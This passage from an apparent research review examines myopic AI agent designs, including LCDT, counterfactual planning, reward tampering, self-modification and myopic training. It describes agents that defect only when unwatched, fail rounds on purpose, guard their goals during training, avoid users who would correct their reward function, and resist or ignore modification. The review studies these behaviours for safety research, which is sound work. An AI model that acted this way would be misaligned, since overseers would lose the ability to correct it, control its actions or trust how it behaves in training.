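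To claim that an agent cares only about its current reward, we need to define that reward independently of the agent's behaviour, for example as "the number the operator types before the door opens". Observers could then find out that the claim was wrong, for instance if the agent accepted a lower number in order to have a copy made.

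## The proposal to remove later decisions from the agent's causal model

The one-step agent's indifference comes from its utility, so its designers have to define the current reward exactly. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger keep the utility unchanged and instead change how the agent predicts the consequences of its choices. Their agent may count rewards far into the future, but it plans as if its actions can't affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones.

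Shimi and Hubinger wanted a system that would not deceive people. They doubted that anyone could define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they looked for a broader restriction that would rule it out along with much else. A limited planning horizon did not satisfy them, because nobody knows how to choose one long enough for the system to be useful but too short for it to deceive. They also thought a discount factor of zero was too weak, citing the experiments in which some of Krueger's agents learned to give to the next day's agent. But those experiments test what a learning algorithm produces, so they don't show that a causal agent whose utility actually is the current reward would give anything away.

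### The algorithm

The proposal is called lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT. To make a choice, an LCDT agent does the following:

1. It draws a causal graph of its situation.
2. It marks every node that is an agent's decision, including its own later decisions.
3. Wherever a path leads from its present decision to a marked node, it cuts the last link, which is the arrow that enters the marked node.
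4. It fills the gap with a prior expectation. The marked node gets the probabilities it would have on average, given how likely the agent thought each of its own present options was beforehand.
5. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the edited graph, as CDT would.

Let $D$ be a later decision and $\pi(a')$ the prior probability that the agent now does $a'$. CDT predicts $D$ with $P(D = d \mid do(a))$, which depends on the act $a$ under consideration. LCDT uses

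$$\bar{P}(D = d) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a') \, P(D = d \mid do(a')).$$

The act $a$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of $a$ can change the prediction.

Suppose an agent adds up its rewards over two days. Tomorrow's version will choose between two jobs, worth 10 and 4. Without help, it picks the better job 30% of the time. If today's version gives up 1 unit of reward to write it a note, that rises to 90%.

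| | Chance of the better job | Value of writing the note | Value of not writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 90% with the note, 30% without | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| LCDT, prior of 50% on writing | 60% either way | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| LCDT, prior of 90% on writing | 84% either way | 8.04 | 9.04 |

The CDT agent writes the note, but the LCDT agent never does, because its prior raises or lowers the values of writing and not writing equally, and writing always subtracts 1. Even an LCDT agent that was 90% sure it would write the note decides against it. The agent knows that writing the note would make it exist, because only the link from the note to tomorrow's choice is missing. But it plans as if tomorrow's version would choose the same job with or without the note.

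### Failing on purpose

Shimi and Hubinger use an imitation task to show why they thought CDT was insufficient. The agent has to match a human's choices over several rounds. In every round but the last, it knows what the human will choose and earns 1 for a match. In the last round, the human copies the agent's choice if the agent was wrong in every earlier round. Otherwise, the human chooses at random.

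Suppose there are five rounds and a match in the last one is worth 10. An agent that matches whenever it can expects 4 from the first four rounds and 5 from the last, for a total of 9. An agent that deliberately fails the first four rounds gets 10. A CDT agent that maximises the sum of all five rewards therefore fails those rounds on purpose, and would do so whenever the last match was worth more than 8. Similarly, a forecaster might give bad answers now to make the world easier to predict later.

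An LCDT agent treats the human's last choice as settled, so it takes the easy point in each of the first four rounds. In the last round, it is indifferent between the two answers. But a one-step CDT agent also takes the four easy points, because it doesn't count the last round until it gets there. The task is a problem for CDT only when the agent's goal spans several rounds.

Another of their test problems concerns an agent that can't tell whether an overseer is watching. The smallest version has one watched step followed by one unwatched step. Defecting at the watched step earns 1 and ends the game. Cooperating takes the agent to the unwatched step, where it has no memory of the first step and defecting earns 4. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ at each step, its expected reward is $(1-p)(1+4p)$, which is highest at $p = 3/8$. So even under the best policy chosen in advance, the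 agent sometimes cooperates when watched and then defects when unwatched.

An LCDT agent assumes that its behaviour does not influence the overseer, so it has nothing to gain by cooperating and always defects. In the comments, Hubinger says this is the purpose of the theory, because a system that is going to do something bad in deployment should also do it in training, where developers can see and correct it.

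### Holtman's planning worlds

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes between the real world, where an agent acts and learns, and the "planning world", the model in which it plans. Designers can deliberately make this model inaccurate. The agent then finds the best act for that model and performs it in the real world. In a comment on the LCDT post, Holtman describes LCDT as a design of this kind, in which the agent starts with a reasonably accurate causal model B, cuts links to get a model C, and does whatever scores best in C.

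A one-step agent fits the same description. One of Holtman's designs plans only N steps ahead, though it acts indefinitely, and with N = 1 it plans for the current step alone. The one-step agent and the LCDT agent both plan in a world with no path from the present decision through a successor's decision to a later reward. The one-step agent's planning world omits the later reward, and the LCDT agent's omits the arrow into the successor's decision.

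To a one-step agent, its successors are therefore like the puddle in the irrigation example, which made no difference to the harvest. To an LCDT agent, its later decisions are like the rain, because its utility may depend heavily on them but it sees no way to influence them. Holtman's formal definition of indifference requires the agent's expected utility to stay the same whatever value a node takes, which is true for the puddle but not for the rain.

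Holtman describes a counterfactual oracle that plans as if people always see a blank screen, so its answers need not be erased in reality. In the comments, Holtman says that such an oracle removes the first link in the causal chain from its answer to people's decisions, while LCDT removes the last.

Deleting a link from an agent's causal model makes the agent indifferent only to effects that run through that link. Holtman designed a paperclip-making agent that is indifferent to the signal from a terminal through which people can change its goal, but the agent may still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Similarly, an LCDT agent could treat its successor's decisions as beyond its influence and still have a use for the computer the successor runs on.

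### Planning through its own later acts

The cuts also remove many harmless plans. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask somebody to open a door, because it assumes the request won't change what the person does. If a human gives the reward, every action looks equally good to the agent. BoMAI's operator typed in the reward, so an LCDT agent in that room would have no reason to do its job. A sensor or an automatic scorer avoids the problem, provided the agent does not mark it as an agent.

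Shimi and Hubinger considered a version in which the agent's influence can pass through one other decision before the cut. This doesn't help, because even that much influence leads the agent to fail on purpose in the imitation task.

An LCDT agent can still pursue some long-term plans. For example, it could start building a paperclip factory today and expect a later version to finish it. LCDT stops the agent from trying to steer the later version's decision, but it keeps the half-built factory's direct effect on the outcome. Suppose starting uses resources worth 1 and a finished factory is worth 10. If the agent's prior gives a probability of $q$ that the later version will finish the factory, starting is worth $10q - 1$, so the agent starts if $q$ is above 10%.

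The prior did not affect the choice about the note, but it does determine whether the agent starts the factory. A commenter on the LCDT post compared two possible priors. If the agent expects to do nothing after the present decision, it will never start the factory. It also won't gather background knowledge or think a problem through, because these help only through later steps. If it expects to go on choosing much as it does now, long-term planning returns. Shimi accepted this as a fair concern about agents that solve problems directly. He and Hubinger hoped instead to use LCDT agents to simulate other systems.

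Even with the second prior, an LCDT agent has little reason to study. Reading a manual is useful mainly because it changes what the reader does next, and the agent cuts that link from its causal model. In reply to a related worry, Hubinger said that learning happens separately from deciding. The agent can learn an accurate model of the world, including its own influence on people, and make the cuts only when it chooses an act. This is coherent, but LCDT then places no limits on the learning process. If that process chooses what to read or which experiments to run, it is making decisions about the agent's later self without the safeguard.

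The choice of prior also matters in forecasting. Redwood Research mentions LCDT as a possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, though it notes that LCDT has problems of its own. LCDT removes the motive to choose a forecast for its influence, but the forecaster can still arrive at a self-fulfilling one. Suppose the invented company's profit becomes $4.2 + 0.6x$ when somebody publishes a prediction $x$, because the prediction affects investors' decisions. An LCDT forecaster that expects itself to publish 6 predicts 7.8. If its developers keep updating the prior to match its latest answers, its forecast climbs towards 10.5, the self-confirming prediction. It predicts 6 only if it expects to publish nothing.

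### The burnt kite

A longer dispute in the comments on the LCDT post began with an example in which a man is flying a kite. The agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. The man can steer left, steer right or gesticulate angrily, and each is equally likely while he has a kite. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10% chance that it burns the kite. It then expects the man to be steering with a probability of 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%. It has to keep this estimate when it considers burning the kite, so it predicts both that the kite will be gone and that the man will probably be steering it.

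The critic argued that nearly everything an agent does changes what somebody is able to do next, so an LCDT agent would either conclude that its actions have no effect or hold a contradictory picture of the world. Holtman replied that the model would still give every act a score, but would picture a man going through the motions with a string attached to nothing. He conceded that bad models can lead to bad decisions. Hubinger was willing to "bite the bullet" and accept the contradiction, since it appears only when the agent decides and does not spoil what it has learned.

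In the critic's next example, the LCDT agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output anyway. It might do this even if it counts that output in full. A one-step agent might also delete itself, but because it doesn't count its successor's output.

Whether an LCDT agent preserves its successors still depends on how someone draws the causal graph. If an arrow runs directly from deleting the successor to free disk space, deletion looks useful to the agent. If the arrow passes through the successor's use of memory, and the agent treats that use as part of the successor's decision, the agent expects deletion to free nothing. A direct arrow from "the successor's computer is running" to a later reward would give the agent a reason to protect the computer.

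Hubinger did not mind if an LCDT agent deleted itself in training, because developers would see this and could correct it. The critic doubted that they could correct enough, because for almost any goal, the agent would accept a terrible outcome for other agents in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger responded by proposing that the agent's goal be to imitate HCH, an imagined process in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies, who can consult further copies. If HCH wouldn't delete itself to save disk space, its imitator shouldn't either.

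### Deciding which nodes are agents

That answer raises a difficulty, because a faithful simulation of HCH behaves as HCH does, so a test that identifies HCH as an agent should identify the simulation as one too. The LCDT agent would then assume that its adjustments have no effect on what the simulated agents do, so it would be bad at improving the simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern and suggested that the agent would look for ways to simulate HCH without running any agents internally, which might be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently.

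LCDT also offers no protection if the agent fails to recognise other agents. If it models a person as a mass of cells, none of which is an agent, it has no link to cut and can manipulate the person as freely as a CDT agent could. It could also manipulate its successor if it modelled the successor as a set of logic gates. Shimi and Hubinger hope that a capable system will form the concept of an agent by itself, as a language model may have to in order to predict human writing. They also suggest teaching it to copy people's habit of seeing agents where there are none. This would be the safer error, although the system would not try to influence anything it wrongly classed as an agent, even when doing so would be useful.

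Holtman points out in the comments that one node in a learned model may represent a whole room, including the people and the furniture, so somebody would have to separate them first. He thinks even imperfect marking would suppress some forms of manipulation.

Even when decisions are marked correctly, an agent can get around LCDT. Suppose a person is about to press button A or button B, and the agent secretly swaps the wires. The swap changes what the person's decision causes but not the decision itself, so LCDT cuts nothing. An agent could do the same to its successor's buttons. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, since it assumes that being seen won't change anyone's behaviour. The critic agreed, but noted that it would have no reason to reveal the swap either. If developers trained away every trick they noticed, the tricks they missed would remain.

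### The two routes compared

A one-step agent needs a precisely defined step and reward. LCDT doesn't need a boundary between steps. It needs a causal graph, a way to recognise every decision in it, and a prior over the agent's own choices. The two designs also remove different motives:

| Motive | One-step reward with CDT | Long-run goal with LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a successor's choices to earn more later | Removed | Removed |
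| Prepare the ground for a successor's work | Removed | Remains if the prior is favourable |
| Manipulate the person who gives the current reward | Remains | Removed, along with the motive to please that person honestly |
| Tamper with an automatic scorer | Remains | Remains |
| Help copies because they probably choose alike | Removed | Removed |

Commenters questioned whether "myopia" was the right word for an agent that still plans far ahead, and Shimi suggested "selective myopia" instead. Holtman judged LCDT, a limited horizon and heavy discounting about equally useful against deception, and all imperfect.

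Designers could also give an LCDT agent a one-step utility. This would help where a successor can affect the current reward, the case the argument for indifference had to exclude. In Redwood Research's chain of forecasts, for example, a one-step CDT agent had a reason to leave its successor a note that made their answers agree. An LCDT agent would treat the successor's answer as settled and try only to predict it. It would still have a reason to alter the recorded score, because no agent's decision lies between the alteration and the reward.

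## Whether a one-step agent remains one

A one-step utility is part of a system's design, which can change. A capable one-step agent could stop being one if it had a reason to edit its own code and found a way to do so. The people who run it could also rewrite it, and it might do nothing to stop them. Its successive versions might also disagree about what to do, which can give an agent a motive to restrict its own later choices.

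### Why a patient causal agent gives up CDT

Xu and Hubinger rejected plain CDT partly because a CDT agent can expect to do better by rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein show why in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), using the example of an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

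1. At t = 1, the agent may rewrite its decision procedure.
2. At t = 2, somebody copies it.
3. At t = 3, each of the two agents may rewrite itself.
4. At t = 4, they play.

At t = 1 there is still only one agent, and its code will determine what both players do. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it turns itself into an agent that cooperates with its copy, it will get 2, so CDT recommends the change. But if the agent has not changed by t = 3, CDT recommends no change, because the copy is now a separate system and CDT treats its choice as beyond the agent's influence. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but only the earlier rewrite would causally affect what the copy does.

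A predictor can provide the same motive. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers an agent that can commit, before the prediction, to taking only the million-dollar box if that box is full. A CDT agent makes this commitment. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the commitment raises the agent's expected winnings to $990,010, which is 99% of a million dollars plus 1% of the $1,000 it takes if the box is empty.

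Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. By CDT's standards, however, an agent should stop using CDT for future dilemmas of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this inconsistency as rational.

### Retro-blackmail

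A case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro-blackmail shows the limits of this change. A researcher has stolen the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million to deactivate it. Being risk-averse, the researcher will release the virus only if fairly sure that the system will pay. After the theft, but before the researcher decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never give in.

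Taking this chance would benefit the system, because the researcher could predict from its original code that it would rewrite itself and refuse to pay, and would then leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on the old code, which the edit cannot affect. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the researcher releasing the virus. If that happens, an agent that can still pay loses $100 million and one that cannot loses $150 million. The edit therefore has an expected cost of $50 million × $p$ and, according to CDT, no benefit. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent with $p$ = 1 would pay $49 million to avoid the edit.

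A CDT agent that is free to rewrite itself becomes one that handles Newcomb-like problems well if they begin after the rewrite. It still does badly on problems that began earlier, so it has not become an FDT or UDT agent.

### When the payoff ends with the step

In the copying case, the agent rewrites itself at t = 1 and collects the extra unit of reward at t = 4. With a discount factor of γ, the rewrite is worth $\gamma^3$, which is 0.73 units for γ = 0.9, 0.125 for γ = 0.5 and nothing for γ = 0. A one-step agent won't give up any reward to replace its decision procedure, so Xu and Hubinger's objection applies to CDT agents that count later rewards. But they asked for an agent that *never* rewrites itself, and an indifferent agent might still do so.

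There is an exception when a predictor acts within the step. Suppose an oracle can edit its code before it answers. An inspector then reads the code and adds 0.2 to the oracle's current reward if the code would cooperate with copies of itself. Editing the code to cooperate now causes a higher current reward, so a one-step CDT agent makes that edit for the same reason as the patient agent at t = 1.

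The edit may remain in place after the test that prompted it. The oracle could satisfy the inspector by adding a narrow exception for today's test or by replacing CDT with FDT altogether. If both earn the 0.2, it has no preference between them. If it happens to choose FDT, its successors inherit a decision theory that lets them do favours for one another, and the oracle had no reason to prevent this.

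If the inspector read the code before the step began, the retro-blackmail reasoning applies instead. The oracle can't change what the inspector found, so it doesn't make the edit.

### Rewriting the goal

An agent might also rewrite its utility function. Omohundro argued that agents will avoid this, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument in a model where every action includes a choice of the agent's next utility function or policy. They compared three ways for an agent to evaluate the future:

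- A hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores everything with its present function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts correctly that a changed successor will act differently.

One example is a chess program that can send the command "return 1" to its own utility function, after which every position counts as perfect. The hedonistic program sends the command, but the realistic program does not, because its successor would then stop trying to win. The ignorant program doesn't account for this effect, so it is indifferent to sending the command.

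Their theorem that realistic agents make only harmless changes assumes a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The proof compares the value of the successor's future under the old and the new policy, and multiplies the difference by γ. At γ = 0 the difference disappears:

| Agent | γ between 0 and 1 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Rewrites its goal | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | Indifferent | Indifferent |
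| Realistic | Keeps its goal, apart from harmless changes | Indifferent |

The hedonistic agent still rewrites its goal at γ = 0 because, in this model, the new function is already used to score the current step. Foresight no longer matters for the other two agents. If sending the command replaced a legal move and lost reward, a one-step realistic program would not send it. If the program could send the command along with its move without losing reward, it might do so.

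*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the formal version of Omohundro's argument. The agent must judge the future by its current utility function, it must foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour, and its reward function must not itself favour self-modification. A one-step agent can meet all three and still have no reason to keep its goal.

A tie-breaking rule could supply the missing reason. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard lets an agent modify itself only if this strictly increases its expected value, and proves that such an agent never modifies itself. He asks, "Why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" Under this rule, a one-step agent would leave its goal alone whenever changing it would not increase its current reward. The rule does not stop other people from changing the agent.

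### No defence against other people's changes

A patient agent has a reason to resist such changes. Holtman's simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) included a long-horizon agent that avoided creating successors whose reward functions would lead them to act against its own reward function. Such an agent also has an incentive to block physical processes that would otherwise corrupt its reward function.

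Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this incentive through a causal influence diagram. They write $\Theta_k$ for the reward function installed at step $k$ and $S_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so it can gain by installing a more generous function. Their alternative is a current-reward-function agent, which at step $k$ scores every future state with the function it has now:

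$$R_t^k = R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

An agent that scores outcomes by today's reward function gains nothing from having a more generous one tomorrow. It may still care which function it will have tomorrow, since that function will guide its action then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account when they plan from agents that plan as if they would go on choosing by today's function.

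A small grid world illustrates the difference. The user wants diamonds, but the installed reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function agent that takes later changes into account | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
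| Current-function agent that ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user does so because of the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

If an agent counts later rewards, its present action $A_1$ affects the next reward function, which affects the next action, the state after that and finally a reward that the agent counts today. The reward for $A_1$ is $R_2^1$, which depends on $S_2$ and the present reward function. A one-step agent counts only $R_2^1$, so the later reward at the end of this path is not part of its utility. It therefore has no reason to protect its reward function, even if it foresees exactly how a change would affect its successor.

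These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose reward function is not private might change it to convince others that it will cooperate. The oracle that edited its code for the inspector was in a similar position.

A one-step agent does not defend itself against changes, which helps operators who want to correct it. This equally helps an intruder who wants to give the agent a long-run goal, and the agent has no reason to report the intrusion or repair the damage. A failing disk could also give the agent a long-run goal.

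The danger is greater because a patient agent, unlike a one-step agent, has a motive to stay as it is. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance at each step that an accident makes a one-step agent patient, and that a patient agent always prevents a change back. After 200 steps, the chance that the agent is still a one-step agent is $0.998^{200}$, or about 67%, and it keeps falling. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* doubts that anyone can guarantee that a one-step agent won't turn itself into another kind, because long-term values seem likely to prevail as a system reasons for longer.

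Even an agent that defends its goal may fail to preserve it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that make slightly suboptimal decisions, including decisions about their own code. Their alignment with the original goal can deteriorate exponentially over successive modifications. Inaccurate knowledge alone did not have this effect in the model.

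A one-step agent can also produce a patient agent without changing itself. It would start a helper program with long-run goals if this raised its current score, just as it would ask to be copied if the request pleased the scorer. It would have no reason to switch the helper off afterwards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a stricter standard called recursive corrigibility. A goal is recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates to it, and any agents it has reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. A one-step goal fails this standard if the most useful helper resists updates.

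### Whether its plans conflict

Some agents have a motive to bind their successors even if nobody changes their code. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that divides the value of a reward $t$ days away by $1 + t$. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can choose between 16 units immediately and 30 units on Wednesday. The 16 units are worth 8 to it on Monday and the 30 are worth 10, so it wants its Tuesday self to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

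An agent that foresees this might rewrite its preferences on Monday or limit what it can do on Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might also make its later self less intelligent or corrupt that self's information. A one-step agent has no motive to do any of this, because on Monday both options are worth 0 to it.

It nevertheless fails the formal test for time consistency. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent puts at step $k$ on the reward of step $t$. They call its discounting time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal by the weights of every step. They prove that this holds if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k > 0$ such that

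$$d^k_t = \alpha_k \, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

As the agent gets older, it may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, but it must not change their ratios. Exponential discounting satisfies this condition, with a multiplier of $\alpha_k = \gamma^{1-k}$ at step $k$. For γ = 0.001, the multiplier at step 2 is 1,000.

No multiplier works at γ = 0, because the one-step agent gives the reward of step 2 a weight of $d^1_2 = 0$ at step 1 and $d^2_2 = 1$ at step 2, and no multiple of 0 equals 1. The one-step agent therefore fails the test, while an agent with any γ between 0 and 1, however small, passes it.

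At step 1, the agent is indifferent between all plans for step 2, so every one of them is optimal. At step 2, only the plans with the highest reward for that step are optimal. This difference between the two sets of optimal plans is enough to violate the definition, even though the agent never reverses a preference about a choice that is still open. The first part of Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses this kind of case.

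*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the 2013 paper, defines time consistency by comparing single policies, and lets an arbitrary rule choose between equally good ones. The agent's plans could then agree just because the rule happened to choose at step 1 what the agent would want at step 2. The 2013 version avoids this by comparing whole sets of optimal policies.

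Time inconsistency can be disastrous for an agent whose horizon is slightly longer than one step. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. An agent that counts the current reward and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. A one-step agent counts only the current reward, so it takes the 1/2 immediately.

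Lattimore and Hutter measure the damage from inconsistency by regret, which is the value an agent loses, judged by its present weights, because its later versions don't follow its present plan. A one-step agent's regret is always zero, since no later choice affects the reward it counts. Lattimore and Hutter also consider agents that know they are inconsistent and treat their later selves as other players in a game. This knowledge makes no difference to a one-step agent, because it still chooses the act with the highest current reward.

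A one-step agent's versions at different times can still disagree about the past. Suppose one course of action brings a reward of 5 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, and another brings 4 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. Monday's version prefers the first, and Tuesday's version prefers the second. But Monday's version makes the choice, and by Tuesday nobody can undo it.

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent could make itself consistent by keeping Monday's weights forever. If a one-step agent did the same, it would pass the 2013 test, but it would count only Monday's reward. From Tuesday onwards every act would be equally good by its weights, so it would be useless.

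CDT itself can also create a conflict if a step contains several choices. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which an agent first decides whether to take one box or two. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if a very reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take one box. The agent must then bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

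| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that bets "right" does worse in both columns than some plan that bets "wrong", so an agent choosing a whole plan in advance would avoid betting "right". Yet once the agent has chosen its boxes, it is almost sure that the predictor foresaw that choice, so CDT recommends betting "right". The agent's desires haven't changed between the two choices. The post argues that this isn't a defect in CDT, because an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like someone else's.

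If each choice is a separate step with its own reward, a one-step agent avoids the conflict. It earns the same at the first step whether it takes one box or two, and it doesn't count the bet's payoff until the second. If both payoffs belong to one long step, it faces the same conflict as any other CDT agent.

### What "stable" can mean

A one-step agent is stable, in the sense that it has no motive to change itself, only if its reward is well defined. If its utility is the score given by the reward function in force when it acts, it gains nothing by installing a more generous one. If its utility is whatever score it receives, installing one does benefit it, and doing so is tampering within a single step.

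Stability can also mean that a property returns after a disturbance. A one-step agent isn't stable in this sense, because if something changes what it maximises, it has no tendency to change back. Defining the reward better doesn't help, since that only makes the agent more exactly indifferent to such changes. A third meaning is time consistency. The one-step agent formally lacks it, but this gives none of its versions a reason to interfere with another.

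Protection against disturbance therefore has to come from outside the agent. For example, operators could restore the system from a verified copy before every step. A one-step agent has no reason to resist this if the restoration happens after its reward is final, but an agent that had already become patient would have a reason to.

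## Whether training on immediate reward produces such an agent

Restoring a verified copy before every step keeps a one-step agent unchanged, but designers must first produce such an agent. They choose a training procedure that adjusts a modern AI system's parameters (the many numbers that determine its behaviour) until the system scores well. The system ends up with whatever goals this produces, rather than goals its designers wrote into its code. Myopic training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes this from myopic cognition, a property of the trained system, and warns that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition. A system trained only on one-step rewards could still end up with a utility function that covers a century.

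The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses "cognitive myopia" for a model that doesn't think about the future at all, and predicts that this would be a considerable handicap. A one-step agent need not be myopic in this sense. It may think hard about the next three months to forecast a share price, but it gives no value to anything that happens after its reward.

### Two goals with the same training record

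Suppose training consists of many one-step episodes. System A values only the reward of the current episode, and system B values the sum of the rewards from all of them. In episode $t$, B's expected utility for an act $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid do(a)] + \sum_{k \neq t} \mathbb{E}[r_k \mid do(a)].$$

If the episodes are isolated, nothing B does in one affects the reward in another, so the second term is the same for every action and B ranks actions exactly as A does. The two systems therefore give the same answers, earn the same rewards and receive the same updates, however many episodes the developers run.

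The two systems behave differently when one episode affects another. In the button game, A presses and B refrains to spare the next version. Policy-gradient training then makes pressing more likely. But B might understand this and press anyway during training, so that the updates don't change its goal. Researchers call this goal-guarding, and it makes B's training record match A's again.

The same ambiguity affects what the score refers to. In the 2019 discussions of counterfactual oracles, one participant compared a system that wants its forecast to be close to the outcome with one that wants the computer to record a small error. The two behave alike in every episode without tampering. Even the first system might try to escape to change the outcome to fit its forecast. The participant concluded that training would have to produce a rather unnatural agent that tries to be accurate while pretending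 it has no influence on what it predicts.

Another participant showed that a training algorithm can evaluate one episode at a time and still favour long-term effects. After each episode, this algorithm keeps the system unchanged if it reached its goal, and otherwise replaces all its parameters with random ones. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of succeeding in each episode. A second has only an 80% chance in its first episode, because it spends effort making later episodes easier, and a 99% chance in each episode after that. The first system lasts 10 episodes on average and the second lasts 81.

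The participant later withdrew the argument as applied to gradient descent, the standard training method, but thought it still held for evolutionary algorithms. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the current episode's score, so it discourages any sacrifice of that score. One person expected these adjustments to shorten a far-sighted system's horizon to nothing. Another replied that a simple agent in the real world would most naturally keep applying its discount factor beyond an episode boundary that exists only in the training process. Both may be right, because gradient descent discourages a long horizon only when it reduces the system's current reward. In isolated episodes, a long horizon has no such effect, except that the system spends some effort thinking beyond the current episode.

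*Non-myopia stories* lists six ways an AI system might acquire a longer horizon. The system might imitate far-sighted people, or the learning process might favour long-term goals because they are simpler. The objective might depend on an estimate of later consequences. The system might trade with other systems, or a long horizon might enable it to deceive its trainers. Researchers have run experiments on the sixth way, meta-learning, in which an outer process selects among learning systems.

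### Learners that cooperate with their later selves

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms exploit effects on later steps that they are supposed to ignore. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to do this is hidden from a learner that doesn't adopt the behaviour even with ample training.

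The main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice, which it can't observe. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last time** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Defected last time** | −1 | −0.5 |

An agent that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The algorithms use γ = 0, so they ought to produce agents that defect. An algorithm fails the test if its agents cooperate more often than they defect.

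In the basic version, each agent's policy is a single number that determines how likely it is to defect, and a simple policy-gradient algorithm adjusts this number. Population-based training adds an outer loop around many agents that learn in parallel. After every $T$ steps, the loop ranks the agents only by their reward at the last of those steps and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also varies the agents' learning rates.

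| Training method, all with γ = 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | Agents defect |
| Population-based training, large population and short intervals | Agents often cooperate, even with T = 1 |
| Policy gradient with a second policy-gradient algorithm as the outer loop | Agents cooperate only if T is above 1 |
| Q-learning from an ordinary start | Agents always defect |
| Q-learning from a special start | Agents mostly cooperate in 10 of 30 runs |

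The second policy-gradient algorithm maximises the sum of the last $T$ rewards, so when $T$ is above 1 it directly rewards an agent for helping its later self. That explanation doesn't cover population-based training with $T = 1$. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also responds to a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and so tends to get a higher current reward.

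They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the new defector gets 0.5 because the previous agent in its environment cooperated, but the original defector gets −0.5. The outer loop then replaces the original with a copy of the new defector. A step later, both defectors get −0.5 because the previous action in each of their environments was also to defect. The three cooperators still get 0, so the next copies come from them.

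Q-learning has no outer loop, but it can pick up the same correlation because it averages rewards over periods when the agent behaved differently. Suppose an agent spends half its time in phases when it cooperates 90% of the time, and half in phases when it defects 90% of the time. Its average rewards are:

| | Cooperative phases | Defecting phases | All phases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.18 |
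| **Defect** | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.32 |

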